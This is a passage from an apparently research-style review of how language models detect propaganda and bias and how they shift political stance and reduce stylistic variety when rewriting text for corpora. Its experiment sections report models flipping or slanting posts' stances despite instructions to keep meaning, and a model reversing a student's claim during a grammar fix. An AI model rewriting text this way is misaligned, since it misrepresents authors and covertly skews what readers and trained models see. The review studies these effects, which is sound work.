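*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect the second explanation. Its annotators worked on Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian posts from Telegram, a messaging platform. The techniques they found hardest to detect included straw men, red herrings, deliberate vagueness and false equivalence, all of which can pass for ordinary reasoning. False equivalence is a particular problem for a rewriting model because it makes the treatment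 of two positions look fair, and an instruction to be balanced could even produce it.

Surface features still carry some information. In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), six annotators labeled articles from regular and alternative news sources, and the label "propaganda" correlated strongly with "exaggeration". The paper treats this as support for analyzing propaganda through style. But the annotators included the experiment's designers, and the correlation could also mean that the annotators used exaggeration as a shortcut for recognizing propaganda.

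### How far annotators agree

For the PTC corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues hired professional annotators because learning 18 techniques takes too long for casual online workers. Two annotators marked each article independently, then met with a third person to discuss every marked passage and settle on a final version. The whole corpus took 395 hours.

The researchers measured agreement with gamma, a statistic for tasks in which annotators must both find a passage and label it. Gamma pairs up the two annotators' passages in the way that fits best. It then adds up penalties for passages that only partly overlap, have different labels or have no partner, and compares the total with what random marking would produce:

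γ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A gamma of 1 means perfect agreement. A gamma of 0.25 means the annotators disagreed three quarters as much as they would have by chance.

When the question is only whether a text is propaganda, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c),

where p is the share of texts on which two annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each annotator calls half the texts propaganda, c is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.8 means that they agree on 90 percent of the texts. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can handle more than two annotators.

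For comparison, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, labeled 500 real news articles and 200 articles written by Llama 3.1 as propaganda or not. Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023), in *HQP*, paid online workers to do the same for 30,000 tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian war. Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, then asked three annotators to name the main technique in each of 355 tweets that the HQP workers had labeled propaganda. The researchers later repeated this on a new sample, showing the annotators a model's suggestions.

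| Task | Texts | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark phrases and name the technique, working alone | PTC news articles | Da San Martino and colleagues | γ = 0.24 to 0.28 |
| The same, comparing each annotator with the final version | PTC news articles | Da San Martino and colleagues | γ = 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Name the main technique, working alone | HQP tweets | Sahitaj and colleagues | α = 0.12 |
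| The same, with a model's suggestions | HQP tweets | Sahitaj and colleagues | α = 0.59 |
| Propaganda or not | HQP tweets | Maarouf and colleagues | κ = 0.71 |
| Propaganda or not, before discussion | Real news articles | Jose and colleagues | κ = 0.60 to 0.62 |
| Propaganda or not, after discussion | Real news articles | Jose and colleagues | κ = 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Propaganda or not | Articles by Llama 3.1 | Jose and colleagues | κ = 0.81 to 0.85 |

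The three statistics have different scales, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. Still, people seem to agree far more on whether a text is propaganda than on which phrases make it propaganda.

The higher PTC figures, 0.39 to 0.74, measure how well each annotator agreed with a final version they helped write, so they don't show that two people working separately would agree. Annotators originally disagreed mostly about whether a passage contained any technique, not about which one. The teams kept only 53 percent of the passages that a single annotator had marked (70 percent for one annotator and 31 percent for another), so how much of an article counts as propaganda depends a lot on who reads it.

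The kappa for the Llama articles is high because the test was easy. Jose and colleagues had prompted Llama to write either a passionate, one-sided article that manipulates the reader or a neutral one without loaded language, and an ordinary editorial or leaflet lies somewhere between the two. With real news, agreement began at about 0.6 and passed 0.8 only after the annotators discussed their disagreements. All three annotators belonged to the same research group, which may have made it easier for them to agree.

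The rise in agreement from 0.12 to 0.59 in the study by Sahitaj and colleagues should be read with caution for a different reason. The annotators saw the same passages with the same suggested labels, so they would probably have agreed more even if the suggestions were wrong. Their majority choices also closely matched the model's overall label for each tweet (κ = 0.84), which they could not see. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that annotators may rely too much on such suggestions. Time per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds, but the resulting labels may mostly reflect the model's judgment.

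### When the label depends on the side

Maarouf and colleagues gave their workers a 1939 definition of propaganda: expression deliberately designed to influence other people's opinions or actions toward predetermined ends. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every leaflet and campaign speech. The guidelines therefore add rules for the specific conflict, such as counting pro-Russian slogans as propaganda.

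Two of the paper's example tweets show the effect. Both use loaded language and demand action, but only one is labeled "propaganda". That tweet accuses Western leaders of an irrational drive toward a third world war, calls NATO a criminal enterprise and urges readers to join protests. The other, written mostly in capital letters and labeled "not propaganda", demands an end to Russian aggression, a closed sky over Ukraine and Russia's exclusion from the UN Security Council.

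This labeling rule is defensible, since Russia invaded Ukraine and the two demands are therefore not morally equivalent. Maarouf and colleagues also wanted to detect one particular propaganda campaign, and they acknowledge that no universal rule identifies propaganda. But a classifier trained on these labels could learn which side to flag as well as which techniques. If a developer used it to choose pages for rewriting, the same rule would affect the corpus.

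Maarouf and colleagues kept revising the guidelines until agreement in a trial passed 0.8, and they redid batches of tweets in which two workers agreed poorly. The kappa of 0.71 therefore partly measures how well the workers followed the guidelines.

Even so, some labels look doubtful. Sahitaj and colleagues discuss a tweet that HQP labels propaganda but that they think reads more like analysis or irony. The tweet lays out the "logic of the events", in which Russian media have told their audience for years that Ukraine is aggressive, and now the West's reaction has surprised Moscow. Such a tweet has to repeat the Russian claim to comment on it, and a rewriter could easily mistake the comment for the claim.

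In another tweet, someone argues that Russian propaganda works because large parts of Western and Muslim societies are in a deep cultural crisis and don't respect the truth. Llama 3.3 labeled three persuasion techniques in it, including a red herring. Sahitaj and colleagues accept those labels but think it's debatable whether the tweet is propaganda, because people also make such criticisms in normal political debate. They conclude that identifying propaganda requires considering context and intent as well as techniques. Philosophers who define manipulation by what the manipulator believes would agree that techniques alone aren't enough.

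### Annotators' own politics

Several researchers suspect that annotators' politics affect their labels. Da San Martino and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the average annotator in their preliminary experiments was unlikely to recognize even clear propaganda that matched the annotator's own beliefs. This was one reason the team hired professional annotators.

*Quantifying Media Influence on Covid-19 Mask-Wearing Beliefs* (2024) recruited its annotators from a single university campus that leans liberal. The paper acknowledges that this inevitably biased the sample and recommends measuring annotators' politics before they start. It also notes that annotators saw only single paragraphs, which could mislead them whatever their politics. Hosts such as Tucker Carlson often quoted a Democrat's case for masks word for word before calling it hypocritical, and a paragraph with only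 the quotation seems to support masks. Rewriters that receive a page in short pieces could make the same mistake.

*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) chose its annotators more carefully. The nine people who marked propaganda techniques in Indian news articles came from a range of ideological positions. They met after each round to compare labels and continued until agreement was satisfactory. A mixed group makes it less likely that one camp's view prevails, but discussing labels until people agree removes the disagreements that could show whether politics affected the labels. To find out, researchers would need to keep each annotator's first labels and compare them with that person's politics.

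### How well models detect bias

Wikipedia's editors have applied its detailed neutral point of view policy for years, so it offers a good test of whether a model can follow a written standard. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, used pairs of passages from Wikipedia's history: text that an editor had judged biased, and the editor's corrected version. They gave models 300 of these passages, half of them uncorrected, and asked whether each one was biased.

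The models were ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4. Each was tested with six versions of the prompt, which contained a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's policy, or the policy with extra detail about biased language, each with or without ten worked examples. This produced 5,358 usable verdicts.

Overall accuracy was 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best combination of model and prompt, GPT-4 with Wikipedia's policy and no examples, reached about 64 percent. For each model, the differences between prompts were too small to be statistically significant, so including the full policy did not reliably help a model apply it.

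The models also erred in different directions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 percent of the passages biased, although only half were. Examples reduced this to 59 percent. Mistral-Medium tended to call biased passages neutral, and GPT-4's errors were roughly balanced. Since the passages and prompts were the same, these differences must come from the models. Switching models could therefore greatly change how many pages a pipeline flags, even with the same prompt.

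The models did best on passages with an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant", but reacting to such words also caused false alarms. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite for not supporting armed guards in schools. GPT-4 flagged this as an opinion stated as fact, though the passage only described the advertisement. A rewriting model that made this mistake might remove the insult and leave readers unsure what the advertisement claimed.

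Jose and colleagues found similar errors in much smaller models they had trained on the PTC corpus. One flagged name calling in a report that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless". Another flagged "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving. Mentions of "our state" or "our community" are common in local politics, so models that make such errors could mark a lot of harmless writing as propaganda.

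The 64 percent is a better result than it seems, because people find the task hard too. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which online workers found the biased word in a Wikipedia passage only 37 percent of the time. The corrected passages may also have contained bias that the editor missed, in which case a model that flagged them would have been right. The models were also better at fixing biased text than at finding it.

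All three models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the experiment provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026. It may provide better evidence about existing rewritten corpora, since developers tend to use small, cheap models for rewriting at scale, and SafeWeb's rewriter is from 2024.

Piskorski and colleagues tested whether five somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 27B, could identify which of six broad persuasion strategies a sentence used. The models were given no examples or special training, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. When tested on one strategy at a time, they did best on attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, with scores mostly between 0.4 and 0.5. For distraction, which includes straw men and red herrings, no score was above 0.28. The models thus had trouble with some of the same calm techniques as the annotators. Their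 low scores may partly reflect errors in the human labels, which are least reliable for these techniques.

Models, like people, do better when they judge a whole text. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports substantial agreement between GPT-4o-mini and human experts on which posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were propaganda. The study counted a post as propaganda if it used rhetorical techniques in a deliberate attempt to shape perceptions or direct behavior toward an agenda. The Elm Court leaflet would fit that definition. If the definition covers both manipulation and advocacy, agreement with experts doesn't show that a model can tell them apart.

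None of these results shows whether models treat left and right alike. The Ashkinaze and Piskorski studies measured how often models err, not which side the errors hurt. A good test would keep the technique fixed and swap the side, for example by giving a model the same angry leaflet from tenants and from landlords. Sahitaj and colleagues give a reason to expect a difference. Citing a 2024 study of how party cues affect models' labels, they warn that models may show stronger systematic bias than human annotators on politically sensitive material.

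### Can anyone define neutrality?

Some researchers think the search for a neutral standard is a mistake. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out that bias in statistics means a difference between an estimate and the truth. Political bias would then mean a deviation from neutrality, but neutrality is not well defined, so political bias isn't either. They prefer to measure ideology by comparing the positions that models express with those of American legislators, judges and voters.

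Their results also show that averages can hide political slant. Many of the 43 models they tested looked moderate overall because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. A rewriter could likewise have no average slant while pushing texts about abortion one way and texts about taxes the other.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model can't avoid taking some kind of position on a political topic, because even silence can favor a side. For instance, the shorter Elm Court rewrite favors the owners by taking no position on the rent freeze.

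The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies to AI. Roughly, procedural neutrality means using the same fair rules for everyone, neutrality of aim means not intending to favor any side, and neutrality of effect means not favoring any side in practice. Rawls thought the last was impossible. A developer could satisfy the first two by giving the rewriter one instruction for all pages and having no wish to help landlords. The corpus could still lose more of the tenants' arguments than the landlords', because tenants' leaflets contain more calls to action.

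The best case for pursuing neutrality anyway is that it can be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz argued. One rewriter can be less one-sided than another even if neither is neutral. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Fisher and colleagues turned this idea into eight techniques for approximating neutrality and evaluated nine models on 7,314 political queries. Refusing to answer was perfectly safe but not very useful. Presenting a range of reasonable views was fair but could give users too much information.

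These techniques suit models that answer questions better than models that rewrite pages. For a rewriting model, refusing to answer would mean deleting the leaflet, and presenting a range of views would mean adding the owners' arguments to the tenants' leaflet. Another of the eight techniques, neutrality through diversity, looks more promising for a corpus. Fisher and colleagues apply it to the whole ecosystem of AI systems, but it could also apply to documents. The leaflet and the notice could both stay one-sided, as long as the corpus contained both.

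Wikipedia approximates neutrality in another way, through argument between editors. Ashkinaze and colleagues mention that the article on clean coal technology contained 39 distinct facts, which editors rewrote 142 times in three years. A rewriting model usually processes a page once, without anyone to object to its changes.

Even if every wording favors somebody, deliberate slant can be worse than the accidental kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

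Researchers can measure slant without a definition of perfect neutrality if they compare how rewriting changes each side's demands. But this assumes that the original pages were comparable. If one side misleads people more often, an accurate rewriter should change more of its text. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing pairs of texts that differ only in which side they support.

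## Experiments on the political direction of rewritten text

Language models can change the political stance of a text while rewriting it, even when told to keep its meaning. The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment on social media posts, which compared how models treated the two sides of 13 contested topics. Two other experiments looked at neutralization, one in which a model removed bias from Wikipedia passages and one in which people wrote essays with a model's help.

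### How the editing experiment worked

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, which also contains their audit of Grok. They started with human-written texts that other researchers had labeled as for or against a particular topic. One set contained tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contained single sentences from the web about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms.

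Nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) rewrote the tweets and turned the arguments into posts. They were instructed to keep "the user's voice and meaning" and to write two or three sentences. The request for tweets had three wordings, which asked for an improved, a more engaging or a more polished version. Each model answered each request five times, producing 15 rewrites per tweet.

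The researchers then scored each text's stance with embedding models, which convert a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they computed one average list for the texts labeled "in favor" and another for those labeled "against". A new text scored near 1 if its list was much closer to the "in favor" average and near 0 if it was much closer to the "against" average. The final score combined the scores from five embedding models, with more weight for the more accurate ones. It put 87 percent of the tweets and 90 percent of the arguments on the correct side. Accuracy was lowest for feminism, at 82 percent.

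If x is the score of the original and y the score of the rewrite, the bias is

β = y − x.

For example, one user tweeted sarcastically that trying to make the world better for everyone "makes me ugly", with the hashtag #feminist. Llama 3.1-8B, which also did the rewriting for SafeWeb, rewrote this as a post by someone proud to stand up for equality, which "makes me unapologetically beautiful". The original scored 0.704 and the rewrite scored 0.965, so β = 0.965 − 0.704 = 0.261.

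The score measures how confident the classifiers are about which side a text is on, so the increase doesn't mean that the post became 26 percent more feminist. Sarcasm makes the original hard to classify, so some of the increase probably comes from plainer wording. Comparing both sides can separate this effect from a change in political direction, which a single β can't do.

### Telling slant from moderation

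Suppose a rewriter receives one text in favor of a policy, with a score of 0.8, and one against it, with a score of 0.2. It could change them in several ways:

| What the rewriter does | Text in favor | Text against | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates both | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0 |
| Makes both clearer or stronger | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0 |
| Pushes both toward "in favor" | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.3 | +0.1 |
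| Moderates only the text in favor | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.2 → 0.2 | −0.1 |

Plain moderation and plain clarification both cancel out in the average. Slant doesn't.

The last row could describe Elm Court if the policy is a rent freeze and the rewriter tones down the tenants' leaflet but not the owners' statement. Someone who examined only the leaflet would see moderation, and would have to compare it with the statement to see that the owners had gained.

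The average β can still mislead if one side starts out more extreme. A rewriter that moves every text halfway to 0.5 would turn 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.4. The average β would then be −0.05, and the rewritten corpus would be slightly less favorable to the policy than the original, even though the rewriter applied the same rule to both sides. It therefore helps to report β for each side as well as the average.

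Tsirtsis and colleagues drew equal numbers of texts from both sides of each topic, up to 200 per side. They used only texts that the classifiers had put on the correct side, and estimated the average β with a statistical model that accounts for repeated rewrites of the same text.

### Which way the models pushed

Google's gemma-3-12b-it had a statistically significant bias on all six tweet topics. It made tweets more favorable to abortion rights, action on climate change, feminism, Clinton and Trump, and less favorable to atheism. Results were broadly similar for the other models and the second set of texts, though the bias wasn't significant for a few combinations of model and topic. In a summary of the experiment, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) also report that models tended to favor gun control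 and marijuana legalization and pushed against the death penalty.

Most of these shifts are to the left in American terms, but the shifts on atheism and Trump are not. A model that makes posts about both Clinton and Trump more favorable might simply be making posts more positive.

These estimates leave out the largest changes, which are rewrites that ended up on the opposite side from their originals. The researchers counted these flips separately because a user would be unlikely to publish them. A pretraining pipeline has no user to reject them, so for a corpus the flips are at least as important as the smaller shifts.

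The table shows how often two of the nine models, Llama 3.1-8B and gpt-5.6-luna, flipped a text. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model of the nine, had some of the lowest rates.

| Topic | Llama 3.1-8B: for → against | Llama 3.1-8B: against → for | gpt-5.6-luna: for → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 1% | 52% | 1% | 19% |
| Climate change | 2% | 47% | 1% | 15% |
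| Gun control | 2% | 28% | 1% | 21% |
| Abortion (web arguments) | 3% | 27% | 2% | 19% |
| Marijuana legalization | 2% | 19% | 1% | 15% |
| School uniforms | 4% | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| Minimum wage | 3% | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Nuclear energy | 2% | 11% | 2% | 11% |
| Hillary Clinton | 3% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Cloning | 4% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Donald Trump | 10% | 9% | 3% | 4% |
| Atheism | 17% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
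| Death penalty | 21% | 1% | 11% | 2% |

Moderation alone can't explain these numbers, because a rewriter that only pulled texts toward the middle wouldn't move them to the opposite side. Classifier errors must account for some of the flips, but they would have to be very lopsided to produce 52 percent in one direction and 1 percent in the other. The climate figures are the least reliable, because the dataset has only 361 labeled tweets on the topic and few of them are labeled "against".

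Bigger models didn't always flip tweets less often. Llama's flip rate for tweets against feminism fell from 52 percent at 8 billion parameters to 42 percent at 70 billion, but Qwen's rose from 30 percent at 8 billion to 36 percent at 32 billion.

The models sometimes refused to edit offensive texts, and the researchers dropped those cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 9 percent of requests to improve tweets, while the other eight models refused less than 2 percent. Refusals could also slant a corpus if they affected one political side more, but the published rates aren't broken down by side.

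### Misread jokes and softened attacks

Some flips look like misunderstandings. One tweet called cracking summer ice "SO ALARMING" and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral treated the alarm as sincere and replaced the hashtag with #ClimateAction, which raised the score from 0.207 to 0.974.

In other cases, the model seems to have reversed the opinion while removing an attack. One user asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 for president. Qwen3-32B rewrote this as a question about whether people were ready to embrace "the power of experience", and the score rose from 0.035 to 0.985.

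The same process may shift atheist text in the opposite direction. When gemma-3-12b-it rewrote a tweet claiming that Jesus "wasn't real" as a post about how his story continues to inspire people, the score dropped from 0.757 to 0.108. Rewriting an atheist's attack on religion removes the attack and leaves text that is respectful toward religion.

If models mainly soften hostility, the slant on each topic would depend on which side is more hostile. That would fit the shifts on feminism, atheism and both politicians, since a softened attack on Trump also counts as a shift in Trump's favor. It fits the shifts on marijuana and nuclear energy less well. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test this explanation. A researcher could test it by giving the models hostile and polite posts from each side and comparing the four groups.

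### A model's stated opinions are a poor guide

A model's stated opinions are a limited guide for developers looking for an unslanted rewriter. The researchers had each model write a statement about each topic and scored it the same way as the posts. Models that expressed a more favorable opinion of a topic tended to push posts further in that direction, with a correlation of 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17 percent (0.41²) of the variation in bias.

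The relationship between the models' stated views and their edits did not hold for atheism. Their statements favored it but their edits tended to push posts against it, so a developer who relied on a questionnaire would have predicted the wrong direction.

Models from different families had largely similar opinions and biases. The researchers suggest this may be because the models learned from much of the same internet text. In that case, using several rewriters on one corpus wouldn't cancel out their slants. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* found that Qwen and Gemma models leaned in opposite directions when they summarized news, so the similarity may not extend to other tasks.

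### Can the scores be trusted?

To check that their scores reflected politics, the researchers repeated the tweet experiment with gemma-3-12b-it, adding a sentence about the model's political views to the start of its instructions. They tested six sentences, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", and also ran the experiment without one. As the sentence became more liberal, the bias toward Clinton rose and the bias toward Trump fell. The bias in favor of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as the sentence became more conservative.

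This is good evidence that the scores respond to political slant, but it doesn't show that zero is in the right place. If the classifiers tended to score any polished post as more feminist, all seven estimates for feminism would be too high, and the trend across them could look the same.

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Its experiments made controlled changes to the wording of political statements. Negations and substituted opposites, which change the meaning, had the largest effect on models' stance judgments, but changes that preserved the meaning also had some effect. Larger models were only partly more robust. The classifiers in the tweet experiment work differently and may be more or less sensitive to wording. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend involving human participants in future work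 to reduce the effect of classifier errors. People could read a sample of originals and rewrites without knowing which is which.

### When the instruction is to be neutral

In the second half of their study of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4 to neutralize text, which none of the models above were told to do. They took 200 passages that an editor had corrected for bias and had GPT-4 correct the original versions, producing 800 rewrites. GPT-4 first wrote a critique of the passage in half of the runs, and half of the runs included an extra instruction to change only what was necessary.

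The researchers compared the words that GPT-4 removed with the words that the editor had removed:

recall = words both removed ÷ words the editor removed

precision = words both removed ÷ words GPT-4 removed

Average recall was 79 percent, so GPT-4 usually removed the words that the editor had removed. Precision was only 37 percent, which means most of what it removed was text the editor had kept. Without a critique, the extra instruction raised precision from 37 to 47 percent but lowered recall from 77 to 67 percent.

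GPT-4 also added more words than it removed, averaging eight added and six removed per passage (not counting common words such as "the"), while editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4. One passage called the photographer Mathew Brady "noted". After a critique, GPT-4 replaced that word with "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

In their own small review, the researchers found that most of the additions were harmless padding and that none added new facts. But small additions can carry a judgment. One passage stated that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is more certain, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another. Ashkinaze and colleagues think GPT-4 arguably followed the policy better here. Still, "claims to" casts doubt on the clinic, and using it for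 a union's figures but not an employer's would create a slant.

The researchers showed 147 people in the United States pairs of rewrites, one by GPT-4 and one by the editor, without saying which was which. The participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70 percent of the time. They also chose it as more fluent 65 percent of the time without a critique and 57 percent with one, so better grammar may have made some rewrites seem more neutral. In a pilot study that allowed ties, people rated 21 percent of the pairs as comparable.

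This approval is weak evidence that a rewriter is even-handed. The participants judged one passage at a time, and a slant can consist entirely of differences between passages. They would probably have called the shorter Elm Court rewrite neutral, since it contains no loaded words. The experiment also didn't test whether GPT-4 made more changes to passages biased in one political direction than in the other.

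### Essays that take no side

Models can make writing more neutral without being told to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked.

Twenty-eight of the 55 used the model lightly, for example to look up arguments or get feedback, and 12 of these refused to have it write any of the essay. The other 27, the heavy users, had it write much of the text. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

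This increase is relative, so if 40 percent of the people writing alone had stayed neutral, about 68 percent of heavy users would have. The paper's introduction describes the result as a 70 percent change from taking a side to being neutral, which sounds like a much bigger effect. The result is statistically significant, although the paper gives two different p-values for it (0.017 and below 0.036).

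The more serious problem is that participants chose how much to use the model. Random assignment makes the 55 people with access comparable to the 45 without it, but it doesn't do the same for the 27 heaviest users. People who don't much care whether money brings happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues sorted people into light and heavy users before analyzing the essays, so they couldn't choose the groups to fit the result, but that doesn't make the groups alike. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would avoid this problem but would dilute any effect.

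Heavy users reported that their essays were less in their own voice, which suggests that the model contributed more than grammar corrections. But models don't always make a text more neutral. In the same paper's study of edited essays about self-driving cars, the models tended to shift the argument toward supporting the cars.

### Is removing a stance a political act?

Removing a text's stance is clearly a political bias if a rewriter does it to one side more than the other. The question is harder when a rewriter removes everyone's stance equally, but even that can favor whoever benefits from things staying as they are, such as the owners of Elm Court.

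The usual reply is that a reference text should have no stance. Nobody wants an encyclopedia to recommend a rent strike, and readers can form better opinions if the text doesn't push them. This is a strong reply for encyclopedias, but it doesn't justify everything that a neutralizing rewriter might do. Wikipedia's policy tells editors to avoid stating opinions as facts, and also to indicate the relative prominence of opposing views. An editor who follows it would attribute the tenants' demands to them, not delete them:

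> In a leaflet, the tenants' union urges residents of Elm Court to withhold the June rent increase and press the council for a rent freeze. The union says that rents have risen 30 percent in two years and that children's bedrooms have mould.

Like the other examples, this version is invented. It and the shorter Elm Court rewrite are both neutral, but the shorter one obscures the disagreement, while this one still includes what the tenants want.

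But attribution can create its own slant. If the owners' calm notice enters the corpus unchanged, it states as fact that rents rose by an average of 3 percent a year, while the tenants' figure now comes with "the union says". This makes the tenants' figure sound disputed, even though both figures are true. Wikipedia's policy also forbids stating facts as opinions, but a rewriter given only the leaflet can't check which of the leaflet's statements are facts.

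A pretraining corpus contains speeches, sermons, reviews and leaflets as well as encyclopedias, and a model may need training on advocacy to interpret it or to help someone write it. A developer who wants a model to describe what people have argued, without arguing it unprompted, could reasonably prefer the attributed version. The choice depends on what the model should be able to do, and people with different politics might choose differently.

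### From posts to pretraining documents

Corpus rewriting differs from all three experiments. The tweets and Wikipedia passages were short, while web pages can run to thousands of words. A longer page gives a model more chances to recognize a joke, unless the pipeline splits it into pieces. The purpose also differs, and a request for a more engaging post may encourage enthusiasm that a request for a textbook chapter would not. An instruction to remove propaganda could strengthen, weaken or reverse the shifts seen in the tweet experiment, where a single sentence about the model's views changed them.

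Grokipedia comes closer in length. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Republicans' biographies move right on average and Democrats' stay in place, much like the last row of the table of hypothetical rewriters. But the most liberal politicians' biographies move left, which the Democratic average doesn't show, so the result depends on which groups are compared.

Grokipedia also shows how an average over a whole corpus could hide a slant. Triedman and Mantzarlis found in *What did Elon change?* that 56 percent of the articles they collected carry Wikipedia's license. Those articles are on average 90 percent similar to the originals, compared with 77 percent for the rest. According to Vlahos and colleagues, earlier studies found that the two encyclopedias differ more than usual on political and controversial subjects. A random sample of pages would mostly contain articles on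 other subjects.

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes models trained over several generations on political tweets written by earlier models. Their output drifted both toward politically neutral content and toward the left. Moderation and slant can therefore occur together, although these models were generating tweets, not rewriting documents.

No published study seems to have measured stance in pretraining documents before and after rewriting. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sorts documents from several training datasets by their stance (support, oppose or neutral) on various policy issues. In RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, it counts 475 documents in favor of an open foreign policy and 307 against. Since the original pages already favor one side, measuring only the rewrites wouldn't show what the rewriter had changed.

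A study of rewritten documents would also need a category for neutral text, which the scores in the tweet experiment lack. Tsirtsis and colleagues tried to reuse their classifiers on Grok's explanations, but found the classifiers inadequate because so many of the claims took no side.

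## Measurements of lost variety in style and voice

Rewriting can make the texts in a corpus more alike, as well as shift the stances they express. Studies of edited stories, essays and posts have mostly found a loss of variety. The size of the loss depends on what the researchers measured, and none of the usual measures detects irony or a preacher's rhythm.

### Three ways to measure variety

One method is to measure how much texts differ in complexity. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, gave each text a score that averaged five features. Four concern vocabulary, such as the share of different words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. If text i has the score cᵢ and the average score is c̄, the variance across n texts is

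σ² = Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² ÷ n.

The variance is low when all the texts are about equally complex, whether they are all simple or all difficult. It misses any difference that doesn't affect complexity, so a furious leaflet and a bland notice can get the same score.

A simpler method is to count the distinct word pairs, such as "rent freeze" or "June increase", in a sample. Stock phrases lower the count. But longer texts contain more pairs, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal length. Misspellings and garbled website menus also raise the count. A thousand pages in the same tone can still contain many different pairs if they cover different subjects.

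Researchers can also convert each text into an embedding and measure how widely the embeddings spread. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and it can be treated as a point in space. Embeddings depend heavily on subject matter, so pages on many subjects can look diverse even if they are all written in a similar style. The published plots also reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which distorts distances.

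These measures can give conflicting results for the same texts. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories. By one measure, the vocabulary within each story became 53 percent more diverse. Yet when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the rewriting, the stories differed less from each other on 45 of 58 stylistic features. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also reports mixed results for paraphrased scientific text, which had denser wording and more complex sentences.

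### How much variety rewriting removes

Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets, in a study since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In the part most relevant to corpus rewriting, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all published before ChatGPT. The 12 prompts asked for changes such as better grammar, plain language or an academic style. The paper reports that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 percent, which is a drop of 11 to 29 percent in the standard deviation, its square root.

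In the main results, which cover two of the prompts, variance fell by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 12 combinations of prompt, model and dataset. Variance rose by 23 percent when Llama 3 rewrote abstracts to improve their grammar, but fell by 29 percent when it rephrased the same abstracts.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewrites kept the core content. An embedding model scored 87 percent of the rewrites above 0.95 for similarity to their originals, and four of the researchers checked 20 pairs of Reddit stories and found almost no differences in meaning. These checks are good evidence that the rewrites stayed on topic, but weaker evidence that they kept each argument.

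A model can reverse a writer's claim by changing only a few words. In an example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. An embedding model would probably rate the two sentences as very similar.

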